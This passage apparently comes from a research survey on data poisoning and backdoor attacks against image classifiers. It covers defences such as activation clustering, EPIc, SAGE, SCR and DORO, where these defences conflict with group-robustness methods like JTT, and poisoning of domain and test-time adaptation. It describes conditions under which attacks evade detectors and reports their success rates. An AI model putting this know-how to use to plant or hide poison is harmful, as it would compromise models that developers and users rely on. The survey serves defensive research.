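- Reclassification. A new network, trained without the suspect cluster, classifies the examples in it. If it mostly gives them one other label instead of their own, the cluster is probably poison. This worked best but requires training another network.

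When 10% of each class was poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, while clusters of raw pixels reached 58.6%. The method also made no errors on traffic signs or on film reviews with a planted signature.

All these tests poisoned roughly 10% or more of a class, and a simplified calculation shows why lower rates are harder. Cutting a Gaussian cloud in half removes about 64% of its variance along the axis being split. Splitting off the poison removes ε(1 − ε)Δ², where ε is the poisoned fraction of the class and Δ is the distance between the poisoned and clean means. K-means favors the split that removes more variance, so to be separated, the poison must be about 2.7 standard deviations away if it makes up 10% of the class, and 8 if it makes up 1%.

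Published attacks have exploited these limits. In *Check Your Other Door!* (2021), spectral signatures and activation clustering failed against a trigger hidden in the frequencies of an image when 0.4% of examples were poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that examples with subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, may not separate well from clean examples, although Tran and colleagues removed some triggers of this kind. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) reports that attackers can also suppress the separation on purpose and still have a high success rate.

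### Poison that is isolated in gradient space

Some attacks use no trigger and instead slightly alter correctly labelled images so that the trained network misclassifies one particular test image. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found that only some of the altered images are needed to cause the misclassification. In one attack on a network trained from scratch, 8% of the 500 poisoned images were enough, whereas in transfer learning about 90% were needed.

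EPIc uses each example's gradient, which describes how the example would change the network's weights. During training, the gradients of effective poisons move towards the gradient of the attacker's target. The poisons are made from different images and their gradients follow different paths, so for a time these gradients resemble neither those of the rest of their class nor one another. EPIc removes examples whose gradients are isolated in this way.

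1. Train normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 passes through the data.
2. Within each class, compute each example's gradient with respect to the input of the last layer, a cheap substitute for the full gradient.
3. Choose a set of medoids, which are examples that together lie as close as possible to all the others. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data.
4. Assign every example to its nearest medoid, and delete any medoid that has no other example assigned to it.
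5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few passes.

If the gradients were single numbers, with values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5, 5.1 and 9, three medoids might be 0.1, 5 and 9. Only the example at 9 has no others near it, so EPIc would delete it. A clean example from a minority group can be isolated in the same way.

On CIFAR-10, the gradient-matching attack succeeded in 45% of trials without a defence. With the smallest set of medoids, EPIc reduced the attack's success rate to 2.3%, while accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%. With the largest set, the success rate fell to 0.7% and accuracy to 87.1%. Spectral signatures reduced the success rate to 10%, and activation clustering reduced it to 11%.

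*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) later tested EPIc against the same type of attack, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. EPIc removed between 19,400 and 20,200 images, but on average fewer than 60 of them were poisoned. Removing that many images at random would have caught about 200 poisoned ones. The attack's success rate still fell from 75–100% to 5–10%. This is consistent with a few poisoned images causing most of the damage, since EPIc may have removed those and kept the rest. It also shows that a detector's true positive rate can be a poor measure of how well it prevents an attack.

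EPIc relies on nearly the opposite assumption to activation clustering, which works only if poisoned examples resemble one another. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman acknowledge that an attacker could evade EPIc by making the gradients of effective poisons cluster together, though they expect this to require a lot of computation and perhaps to weaken the attack.

### The trigger as the strongest feature

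Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that follows from the attacker's goal, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be a network's average output on examples with a given feature when k of its training examples have that feature. The output here is the margin by which the network prefers the example's label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such example:

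s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

For a successful backdoor, g is low when the training set contains none of the poisoned examples and high when it contains all of them, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature with the same number of examples were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, and there would be no reason to flag the planted trigger instead.

To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers used datamodels. A datamodel for an example z gives each training example a weight that estimates its influence on the prediction for z. The sum of the weights of the examples in a training subset approximates the output on z of a network trained on that subset. The researchers estimated the weights by training 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10.

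A feature's strength is approximately the average weight that examples with the feature have on one another's outputs, minus the average weight that examples without it have on those outputs. Finding the poisoned examples then means searching for the group whose members most increase one another's outputs.

An exact search would take too long, so the algorithm starts with a random group and swaps one example in and another out as long as this improves the total. It repeats the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, gives high scores to examples that often end up in the final group, and removes the highest-scoring 10%.

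The table shows four of the eight combinations of attack and poison rate that the researchers tested. Each percentage is accuracy on test images with the trigger, so a low figure means the backdoor works.

| Attack | Share of examples poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 83.7% |
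| Clean-label | 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label, simpler version | 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 84.7% |

With datamodels, accuracy on triggered images came within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images in all eight setups. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points, partly because the method removes far more clean images than poisoned ones. At a poison rate of 1.5%, at least 85% of the removed images are clean.

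The assumption held at first in seven of the eight setups, where estimated strength ranked poisoned images above clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.97. In the other, a dirty-label attack with 5% of examples poisoned, the AUC was only 0.61. A random half of that training set already contained so much poison that one more poisoned image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Using random subsets of 30% raised the AUC to 0.99, and the defence then worked. However, the researchers found the problem by examining images they knew to be poisoned, and a developer without that knowledge would not know which subset size to trust. Training 100,000 networks is also impractical for large models.

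### Poison that is hard or easy to learn

*How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) describes Meta-Sift, a method that assumes a network trained only on clean examples will have a high loss on poisoned ones, however the attacker made them. Meta-Sift makes two passes through the data and selects about 5% of it as very likely clean, rather than trying to find all the poison. Other defences can use this subset as a reference.

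Confusion Training, one of the methods that Han and colleagues tested, relies on poison being easy to learn. It trains a network on the training set being checked, together with clean examples that have random wrong labels. The wrong labels disrupt the ordinary links between images and labels but leave the link between trigger and target label intact. The method therefore treats examples that the network can still fit as likely poisoned.

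These two assumptions are compatible. A plane labelled "bird" because of a coloured pixel is hard for a network that has never been trained on the pixel and easy for one that has. But both assumptions fail in some cases. If an attacker barely changes an image and keeps its correct label, a network trained on clean data may already fit it well. When Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift's ranking in reverse and removed the 1,000 images that looked least clean, they caught between 24 and 105 of 500 poisoned images on average, compared with 10 expected from random removal. Meta-Sift was not designed for this use, but the result shows that many poisoned images did not have an unusually high loss.

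### Comparison with verified examples

Defences that use a reference set need it to be very clean. Han and colleagues report that, in the Meta-Sift study, five defences broke down when less than 1% of their reference examples were poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 was enough to break one of them. Human inspection does not solve the problem, because professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered features but correct labels.

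SAGE, from October 2026, uses a few verified examples of both clean and poisoned data. Han and colleagues trained a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of images, so that pictures with the same label had similar features. For CIFAR-10, they then used two verified clean images from each of the ten classes and two verified poisoned ones. The estimated probability that image i is poisoned is

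ĝᵢ = Σ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σ exp(τ sᵢⱼ),

where the sums run over the verified images j, sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the features of i and j, gⱼ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean images, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes the image if ĝᵢ is at least 0.5. For example, with τ = 13, an image with a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned references and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones gets a probability of 0.83. If its similarity to the poisoned references is only 0.6, the probability is 0.27.

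Against three attacks without triggers, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It also removed about 270 to 510 clean images, or at most 1% of the clean data. It did worse on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisoned images, and against some backdoors. With SAGE, three variants of one clean-label backdoor attack still succeeded 27% to 46% of the time, down from about 90% or more.

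SAGE assumes that the remaining poison resembles the verified poison, so an attacker could try to evade it by making the poisoned images more varied. The developer must also have found two poisoned images already, and so knows that an attack took place and which class it used.

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses only clean reference images, 30 from each class. For each suspect image, it finds the weighted average of the same class's clean feature vectors that is closest to the image's own vector, then subtracts that average from the image's vector. The result, called the residual, is the part not accounted for by the clean images. A large residual may only mean that an image is unusual, so SCR estimates whether a group of images in the class has residuals shifted in the same direction. It flags a class only if this shift is much larger than in most other classes. Within a flagged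 class, it removes images whose residuals extend further in that direction than expected from the clean references.

The November 2026 tests covered twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other two datasets, with between 0.1% and 5% of examples poisoned. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures, and in these tests it was given the target class and the number of poisoned images. FLARE (2025) clusters examples by their activations in many layers. PSBD (2025) measures how predictions change when parts of the network are randomly switched off. Each cell shows the average true positive rate, then the average false positive rate.

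| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 74.1% / 19.9% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% |
| FLARE | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% |
| Confusion Training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% |
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |

On CIFAR-10, Confusion Training found all the poison from four attacks and none from two others, a difference its average does not show. SCR always found at least 98.2% of the poison, and it removed nothing from the unpoisoned datasets. After retraining without the flagged images, average attack success was below 1% on all three datasets.

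SCR's false positives fall mainly on the attacked class. Based on its detection and false positive rates, SCR flagged about 491 poisoned images and 505 clean ones when 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned with a simple patch trigger. If all the clean ones came from the attacked class, that class lost about a tenth of its clean images. Across the three datasets, accuracy on the attacked class was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower than after perfect removal of the poison. The tests covered only attacks with a single target class, which suits SCR because it looks for one unusual class. Without that search, its false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%.

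### When the classes are unequal

Standard benchmarks have classes of equal size, but many real datasets do not. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore made nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes smaller and tested detectors against ten attacks. Their own method, also called RPP, adds random noise to an image and measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change. They assume that a trigger keeps the prediction stable, so they treat an unusually small change as suspicious. They use 100 clean images to set the threshold so that about 5% of clean images fall below it.

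The table gives averages over the ten attacks, calculated from the published results, with the true positive rate again first.

| Detector | Largest class twice the size of the smallest | Largest class 100 times the size |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 43% / 6% | 24% / 8% |
| Activation clustering | 37% / 18% | 15% / 2% |
| Confusion Training | 75% / 13% | 4% / 6% |
| RPP | 91% / 11% | 71% / 13% |

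Lin and colleagues explain that large classes dominate the statistics the other methods rely on, while small classes have too few examples for reliable estimates. RPP scores each image separately, which should make it less sensitive to class sizes, but it still missed more than a quarter of the poisoned images under severe imbalance. The network's predictions also depend on class sizes, so scoring images separately does not remove the problem.

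### Clean references from a shifted distribution

None of these tests used a clean reference set from a shifted distribution. SCR's references come from the same distribution as the data it inspects, and RPP's guarantees assume that its calibration images do too. SAGE's verified images come from the suspect training set itself. Its feature extractor was trained on a different dataset, but that does not show how SAGE would perform if the verified images also came from a different dataset.

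The closest evidence concerns the mix of classes. When Han and colleagues drew the verified clean images at random, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with 180 to 220 when they took the same number from each class. With the random images, SAGE also needed about five verified poisoned images, instead of two, to find a similar amount of poison.

RPP's results suggest that smaller mismatches can also matter. In theory, its false positive rate should be at most about 6% with 100 calibration images and a 5% threshold. Even with mild imbalance, the measured rate was higher than this for seven of the ten attacks and reached 24.7% for one of them, possibly because the network had trained on the inspected images but not on the calibration images, so its predictions were more stable on the inspected images.

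A real shift could have a larger effect. Suppose that clean scores follow a Gaussian distribution and 5% of the reference scores fall below the threshold. If a new camera lowers the scores of all clean images by one standard deviation, 26% of them fall below the threshold, although none are poisoned. A change that affects only one class, such as a new supplier of bird photographs, could produce the kind of shared shift that SCR treats as poison.

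Researchers could use hospital X-rays to test whether a detector mistakes distribution shift for poisoning. They would give the detector verified images from one hospital as a reference, run it on unpoisoned images from another, and count how many it removes. Repeating the test with a known number of poisoned images would show whether the shift also makes the detector miss real attacks. Varying the number of verified images from the second hospital would show how many a developer needs to restore the original detection rates.

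## Experiments in which remedies for shift and defences against poisoning conflict

Examples from minority groups and poisoned examples are both rare and unusual, so a method designed to detect one may also detect the other. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested group robustness methods on poisoned data and poisoning defences on data with minority groups.

### Two ways to guess the groups

A developer who knows the group of every training example can give small groups more weight. Often nobody has recorded the groups, because of privacy or cost, so some methods estimate them. Just Train Twice (JTT), from 2021, does this using a model's mistakes.

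1. Train a model with strong regularisation and stop early. On Waterbirds this took 60 passes through the data, and on the larger CelebA just one.
2. Collect the training examples that this model gets wrong.
3. Repeat each of them many times in the training set (100 times for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA).
4. Train a new model on the enlarged set.

On Waterbirds, many of the early model's mistakes are birds on the wrong background.

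GEORGE, from 2020, relies on clusters instead.

1. Train an ordinary model.
2. Within each class, cluster the training examples by the model's internal features.
3. Treat each cluster as a group.
4. Train a new model to lower the loss of whichever group has the highest loss.

CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond. Blond men are the smallest group and make up 0.9% of the poisoned training set. In Waterbirds, the smallest group is waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2%. The poison made up 1% of examples in most tests and 2% in the subpopulation attack, so it was about as common as the smallest real group.

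### Extra weight for the poison

The researchers used three attacks. The first was a dirty-label backdoor triggered by a white square, and the second was a subpopulation attack on one group. The third was gradient matching, a clean-label attack without a trigger, which they aimed at five test images.

To isolate the effect of the extra weight, they repeated each test but kept every poisoned example out of the upweighted set, leaving it in the training data at its normal weight. These runs appear in the table as "poison held back".

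| Method and data | Attack | Poison selected | Smallest group selected | Attack success, poison held back | Attack success, normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 20.4% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 98.2% | 94.6% | 0.8% | 31.4% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Gradient matching | 100% | 96.2% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| JTT, CelebA | Backdoor | 99.9% | 96.7% | 0.3% | 97.7% |
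| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5% | 93.4% | 0.4% | 15.8% |

Both methods found the smallest group, as intended, but they found the poison at least as reliably. They selected at most 12.5% of the large groups. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 79.3% in normal use and 79.2% with the poison held back, so a developer who checked only that figure would not detect the backdoor, which worked almost every time.

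The gradient matching result is weak evidence. With five target images and three training runs, the difference between 13.3% and 20.0% is one image in one run. The poison was also made from photographs of waterbirds on land, which JTT would mostly have selected anyway.

The jump from 0.3% to 97.7% also needs some care, because 0.3% is not the attack's success rate under ordinary training. JTT selected 9.8% of the large groups on CelebA, and repeating every selected example 50 times raises the poison's share of the training set from 1% to about 7.5%. If the poisoned examples are not repeated, the other repeated examples dilute them to about 0.16%. Ordinary training would leave their share at 1%.

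For the subpopulation attack on CelebA, the researchers compared JTT with ordinary training. They measured the attack's success by the relative loss of accuracy on the targeted group.

| Poison rate (examples) | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, JTT | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 43.3% | 82.2% |
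| 0.5% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 41.1% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 14.1% | 45.0% | 77.9% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 46.8% | 45.6% | 48.2% |

JTT made an otherwise harmless attack effective, and at 2% poison it lost almost all of its benefit. But at 0.5% or less, a developer would still be much better off using JTT, at least against this attack.

An attacker does not need to know the groups. When the backdoor poison came from a whole class of CelebA instead of one group, it still succeeded at least 90% of the time. However, the choice of starting images can matter a great deal. Poison made from any of the three large groups succeeded in 91% to 98% of cases, but poison made from blond men succeeded in only 0.1%. The early model tends to mistake blond men for men who are not blond. When the attacker gives them that wrong label, the model's prediction probably matches it, so JTT does not select them as mistakes.

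Repeating the selected examples more often did not always help the attacker. On Waterbirds, the backdoor succeeded 66.6% of the time with 20 repetitions but only 20.4% with 100. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 46 points in one test at 2% poison.

### Minority examples removed with the poison

For the reverse test, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used EPIc, which repeatedly removes training examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest of their class. EPIc eventually removed almost all the poison. It removed examples from the smallest group at a similar rate, but far fewer from the large groups.

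The researchers repeated the comparison but prevented EPIc from removing any minority examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy under the backdoor attack on CelebA samples of different sizes.

| Share of CelebA used | Minority examples protected | EPIc as designed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8% | 40.5% | 14.3 points |
| 20% | 52.3% | 43.1% | 9.2 |
| 50% | 50.3% | 46.4% | 3.9 |
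| 100% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 2.3 |

The largest loss occurred on the smallest sample. On the full dataset, the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure, so three runs are not enough to show that EPIc did any harm there. On Waterbirds, the loss was between 3.2 and 6.7 points, depending on the attack. Overall accuracy stayed close to 94% or above throughout, so anyone measuring only that would have missed the losses.

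A similar problem appeared in federated learning, where many users train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a central server. Some servers limit poisoning by combining these changes with rules that ignore extreme values. Taking the median of each change instead of the average left overall accuracy intact but lowered worst-group accuracy by 23.7 points. Two other rules lowered worst-group accuracy by 43 to 55 points and overall accuracy by 11 to 19. When only a few users have examples from a minority group, their changes look extreme even though the users are honest.

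Group robustness training can also weaken a defence applied after training. STRIP detects triggers by perturbing an input and checking whether the model's prediction stays unusually confident. When the model was trained with JTT, no confidence threshold separated triggered photographs from clean ones. The researchers suspect the cause is JTT's strong regularisation, which lowers the model's confidence on all inputs.

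### Using EPIc and JTT together

A developer could try to get both benefits by running EPIc to find suspected poison and then excluding it from the examples that JTT repeats. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried this with the backdoor attack on Waterbirds, stopping EPIc at three different points.

When the removal of suspected poison stopped early, the minority examples survived, but so did enough poison for JTT to strengthen. Continuing longer removed the poison along with most of the examples JTT needed. Reducing attack success below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. With a perfect detector, the same combination would have kept worst-group accuracy above 80% and attack success below 1%, so JTT can work on poisoned data if another method identifies the poison.

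### What the theorem about loss proves

The paper also presents a theorem about methods that select examples by their loss. It assumes two classes, two backgrounds and dirty-label poison. The attacker takes examples from the group that the model classifies most confidently and switches their labels. If the model gives those examples an average probability of 95% for the correct label, it gives the switched label an average of 5%. No real group can have a lower average probability for its correct label, because the model would then have to be more confident in the wrong label for that group than it is in the correct label for this one, and the theorem assumes that no such group exists.

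Let μ_p be the average probability the model gives to the label of a poisoned example, and μ_c the average for a clean group. Suppose both probabilities have the same standard deviation σ and are independent. For any δ between 0 and 1, if

σ ≤ √(1/√(1 − δ) − 1) × (μ_c − μ_p)/2,

then a random poisoned example has a higher loss than a random clean one with probability greater than 1 − δ. The proof takes the midpoint between the two averages and uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean in one direction.

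The condition is strict. With δ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.5 between the averages, σ can be at most about 0.04. Some of this strictness comes from the proof. Applying the same inequality directly to the difference between the two probabilities would allow σ up to 0.08, and if that difference were Gaussian, σ could be as high as 0.21.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues conclude that a loss threshold will fail to separate poison from minority groups. But under the theorem, poison nearly always has the higher loss, which would make the two easy to separate. If poison averages 0.05, a minority group averages 0.55 and σ is 0.04, the midpoint of 0.3 is more than six standard deviations from each average. A rule that discarded everything below 0.3 and gave extra weight to uncertain examples above it would work almost perfectly. The theorem therefore shows only that a rule favouring the highest losses selects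 poison first.

Separation is harder when the probabilities overlap, as they appear to in CelebA. In a model trained without poison, blond men had an average loss of 1.90, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.15. Men who were not blond had an average loss of 0.07, so switching their labels would give a probability of about 0.07. These conversions are rough, because an average loss does not determine an average probability. But with a gap of only 0.08, the theorem would require σ to be at most about 0.006, which is implausible for photographs of different people.

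The theorem does not cover clean-label poison. Yang and colleagues, who designed EPIc, found that the poisoned images responsible for an attack's success did not have the highest loss. Dropping high-loss examples removed many clean images and failed to stop the attack.

### Ignoring the very highest losses

One way to reconcile the two aims is to give more weight to examples with high losses but ignore the most extreme ones. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) does this by modifying distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the worst case among distributions close to the training distribution. One version of DRO minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest losses.

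In each round of training, DORO sorts the current batch by loss, ignores the fraction ε with the highest losses, and applies DRO to the rest. Suppose 10,000 photographs include 100 poisoned ones with the highest losses and 90 of blond men with the next highest. CVaR with α = 2% would train on the worst 200, half of them poisoned. DORO would ignore exactly the poisoned photographs if ε were 1%, but it would also ignore every blond man if ε were 2%.

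The right ε is hard to know, and applying it to each batch makes the filtering less exact. In a batch of 128 with ε = 1%, DORO ignores one example. If 1% of the data is poisoned, about 37% of such batches contain at least two poisoned examples, so at least one remains. About 28% contain none, so DORO ignores a clean example.

Zhai and colleagues first showed that outliers were a cause of DRO's poor results. On COMPAS, a set of records used to predict reoffending, DRO was less accurate than ordinary training and its accuracy jumped up and down. After they removed the 1,000 hardest-to-fit of the 5,049 training records, DRO became stable and accurate. When they then switched 20% of the remaining labels, DRO became much worse, while ordinary training became only slightly worse.

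The table shows the worst accuracy on any of the groups they defined, which could overlap.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments, online comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

On CelebA the best ε was 0.5%, and too large a value lowered worst-group accuracy. The researchers chose the settings and the final model using a validation set in which every example's group was known, which many developers don't have.

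These tests cover outliers already in the data and random label errors, but not deliberately designed poison. DORO should do well against the dirty-label poison in the theorem because that poison has the highest losses. It would probably miss the kind of clean-label poison that EPIc targets.

The method's guarantee also weakens when the minority is as rare as the poison. If α is the size of the smallest group and σ is now an upper limit on the root-mean-square loss, the average loss of the worst group is at most the larger of

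3 × (DORO's loss) and (3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)).

With 1% of the data contaminated and the smallest group making up 20% of the dataset, the term on the right is about 1.5σ. If the smallest group makes up only 1%, as in CelebA, the term is about 30σ, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

### Treating contamination and shift as separate problems

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that DORO's guarantee applies to the best possible solution, but its training procedure is not guaranteed to find that solution. They also criticise methods that describe contamination and shift with a single set of possible distributions. In one such method, removing the shift leaves a variant of CVaR, which gives weight to the largest losses, whereas a defence against outliers should reduce their weight.

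Their own approach treats the two problems separately. An adversary may replace a share ε of the clean training set, as under nasty noise. The test distribution may also differ from the clean one by a Wasserstein distance of at most ρ. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If changing a background moves an input by a distance of 2, and a shift changes the background of 10% of inputs, ρ must be at least 0.2.

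For linear models with suitable losses, preparing for the worst shift of this size is equivalent to minimising

(average loss on clean data) + ρζ‖w‖,

where w is the vector of weights and ζ limits how steeply the loss can change. The shift has become a penalty on large weights, and only the contamination remains. At each training step, the algorithm needs an average over the clean examples, which it estimates with a method that outliers can move only slightly. The result is within a constant times √ε of the best achievable value, so reducing the poison from 4% to 1% halves the guaranteed error.

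Li and colleagues describe this as the first efficient algorithm with a rigorous guarantee for both problems together. It does not cover deep networks. It also does not resolve the conflict over minority groups, because an adversary allowed to replace 1% of the data could remove every image of a blond man from CelebA.

The penalty may also encourage a model to use the wrong features. It has the same form as the penalty in Moayeri and colleagues' analysis of adversarial training, where the ℓ2 version favours using a spurious feature alongside the core one. A model protected against small changes to every input could therefore depend more on the background.

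*Contextures* (2025), which looks back on DORO as its own earlier proposal, questions whether many DRO methods perform well under a real shift, which it considers much harder than achieving a low DRO loss.

### Clean references and easy poison

Detectors that compare the training data with a small reference set of clean examples might avoid the conflict, but a randomly chosen set would contain few minority examples. Among 100 random Waterbirds photographs, about one would show a waterbird on land, and about 30% of such sets would contain none. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these detectors to remove minority examples too, although they did not test this. They suggest a reference set with equal numbers from each group, but note that it may be hard to collect enough minority examples and keep poison out.

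A developer may already have a suitable reference set for a detector. In tests, JTT and DORO both used a validation set with known groups to select the final model. That set could also serve as the reference if an attacker could not reach its source. A useful experiment would give such a set to a detector before running JTT and measure both attack success and worst-group accuracy.

Other detectors look for poison that is easy to learn, so they should spare minority examples, which are hard to learn. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues object that a realistic attacker can insert only a few poisoned examples, and these are also hard to learn. Such a detector would catch strong attacks but miss weak ones, which JTT could then cause to succeed.

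### Poison in unsupervised domain adaptation

Adapting a model to new data gives an attacker another way to attack it. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer has labels for the source data but not for the target data. Popular methods train a network to classify the source examples while making its internal features similar across the two domains. A labelled "2" from the source should then have features close to those of the unlabelled 2s from the target.

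Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, proved that this can fail even when training appears to succeed. Their bound is

target error ≥ M − source error − D,

where D is the distance between the two domains' features and M measures how much the correct labels of the two domains disagree once the network has turned inputs into features. Training reduces the source error and D. If both reach zero while the network has placed the target's 1s on top of the source's 2s, the error on those digits is total. The developer cannot measure M without target labels.

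The researchers also constructed a case in which two solutions, one correct and one badly wrong, fit the available data equally well. A little false information about the target's labels could then determine which solution resulted.

To test this, they added mislabelled images to the source data, equal in number to 10% of the target set. The poison consisted of source images in one version and target images in the other. DANN, CDAN and MCD are adaptation methods. MNIST, USPS and SVHN contain digits, and the last two tasks use photographs of office objects.

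| Method and task | Accuracy on target, no poison | Mislabelled source images | Mislabelled target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN, MNIST to USPS | 92.2% | 93.4% | 1.0% |
| CDAN, USPS to MNIST | 95.9% | 92.9% | 3.0% |
| MCD, SVHN to MNIST | 96.2% | 85.9% | 1.0% |
| DANN, Amazon to Webcam | 85.4% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| DANN, DSLR to Amazon | 64.7% | 44.3% | 17.6% |

Mislabelled source images usually had little effect, because many correctly labelled ones offset them. The mislabelled target images were the only target images with labels, so nothing offset them. On digits, accuracy fell far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the poison trained the network to give a consistent wrong answer for each class.

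The office tasks suffered less, which Mehra and colleagues attribute to the network's pretraining on ImageNet. The last row is an exception because the target set, Amazon, is about five times as large as the source set, DSLR. Poison equal to 10% of the target therefore amounted to about half the clean source data, and even mislabelled source images did serious harm.

A developer could look for labelled images that seem to come from the wrong domain, since DANN already trains a component to tell the domains apart. That check would be less reliable against another version of the attack, which used poisoned images that looked like source images but contained faint traces of target images. This version was highly effective against some methods but much weaker against CDAN on some tasks.

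### Poison that arrives during use

Test-time adaptation updates a model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. Many methods adapt batch normalisation, the step in which a network subtracts the mean of each internal feature and divides by its standard deviation. They calculate the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of inputs, which helps the network adjust to a new camera or bad weather. However, one user's input can then change the answer another user gets.

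Suppose a feature normally has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model classifies an image as a waterbird when the normalised value exceeds 0.1. An unaltered photograph with a value of 1 is well above this threshold. If 10 of the 200 inputs in its batch have a value of 20, the batch mean becomes 1 and the standard deviation about 4.5. The unaltered photograph's normalised value then falls to 0, and the model classifies it as a landbird.

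*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on six test-time adaptation methods. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, 10 malicious inputs in a batch of 200 made the model give a chosen wrong answer for another user's image at least 92.8% of the time. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 10 malicious inputs succeeded about a quarter of the time, and 40 succeeded 83% to 93% of the time. But the attacker knew the model's current weights and could read everyone else's inputs in the batch, as a malicious insider might.

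A partial defence mixes the batch's statistics with those from training. In the example, giving the training statistics a weight of 0.6 produces a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the clean photograph scores 0.2 and the model classifies it correctly again. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this weight reduced accuracy on corrupted images only slightly. Using it together with training statistics alone in the last few layers cut the attack success rate by about 50 percentage points in a standard model, though a larger number of malicious inputs could still overcome the defence. A larger weight on the training statistics gives more protection against poisoning but less adaptation to shift.

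Other researchers also found that models that adapt at test time are vulnerable to poisoning. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reports that a few poisoned inputs can quickly lower accuracy. *MedBN* (2024) found earlier defences to be of limited use and proposes a defence that developers can add to most adaptation methods.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that some of these results depend on unrealistically strong attackers. They instead consider an attacker who knows only the model's initial weights, cannot see other users' inputs and has to act while the model is adapting. The table shows error rates for other users on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the error rate without adaptation was 43.8%.

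| Adaptation method | No attack | Most damaging of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% |

TENT, which makes the model more confident about every input it receives, did much worse under attack than a model that never adapted. CoTTA and ROID kept nearly all of their benefit. Both keep a running average of the model's weights, which reduces the influence of a few bad inputs. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, however, TENT still helped under attack, with an error rate of 78.0% compared with 82.1% without adaptation.

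Su and colleagues also recommend confidence thresholds, which stop a model from learning from inputs it is unsure about. These thresholds could cause the same conflict found in training data. If a model is least confident about minority groups, it will adapt least to them, and an average error rate like those above would not reveal this disparity.

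## Measurements of the web and reports of real poisoning

Most of the experiments above start with poison already in the training data. A real attacker first has to get it there, and the chance of success depends on how developers collect text and images from the web.

### Expired domains and timed edits

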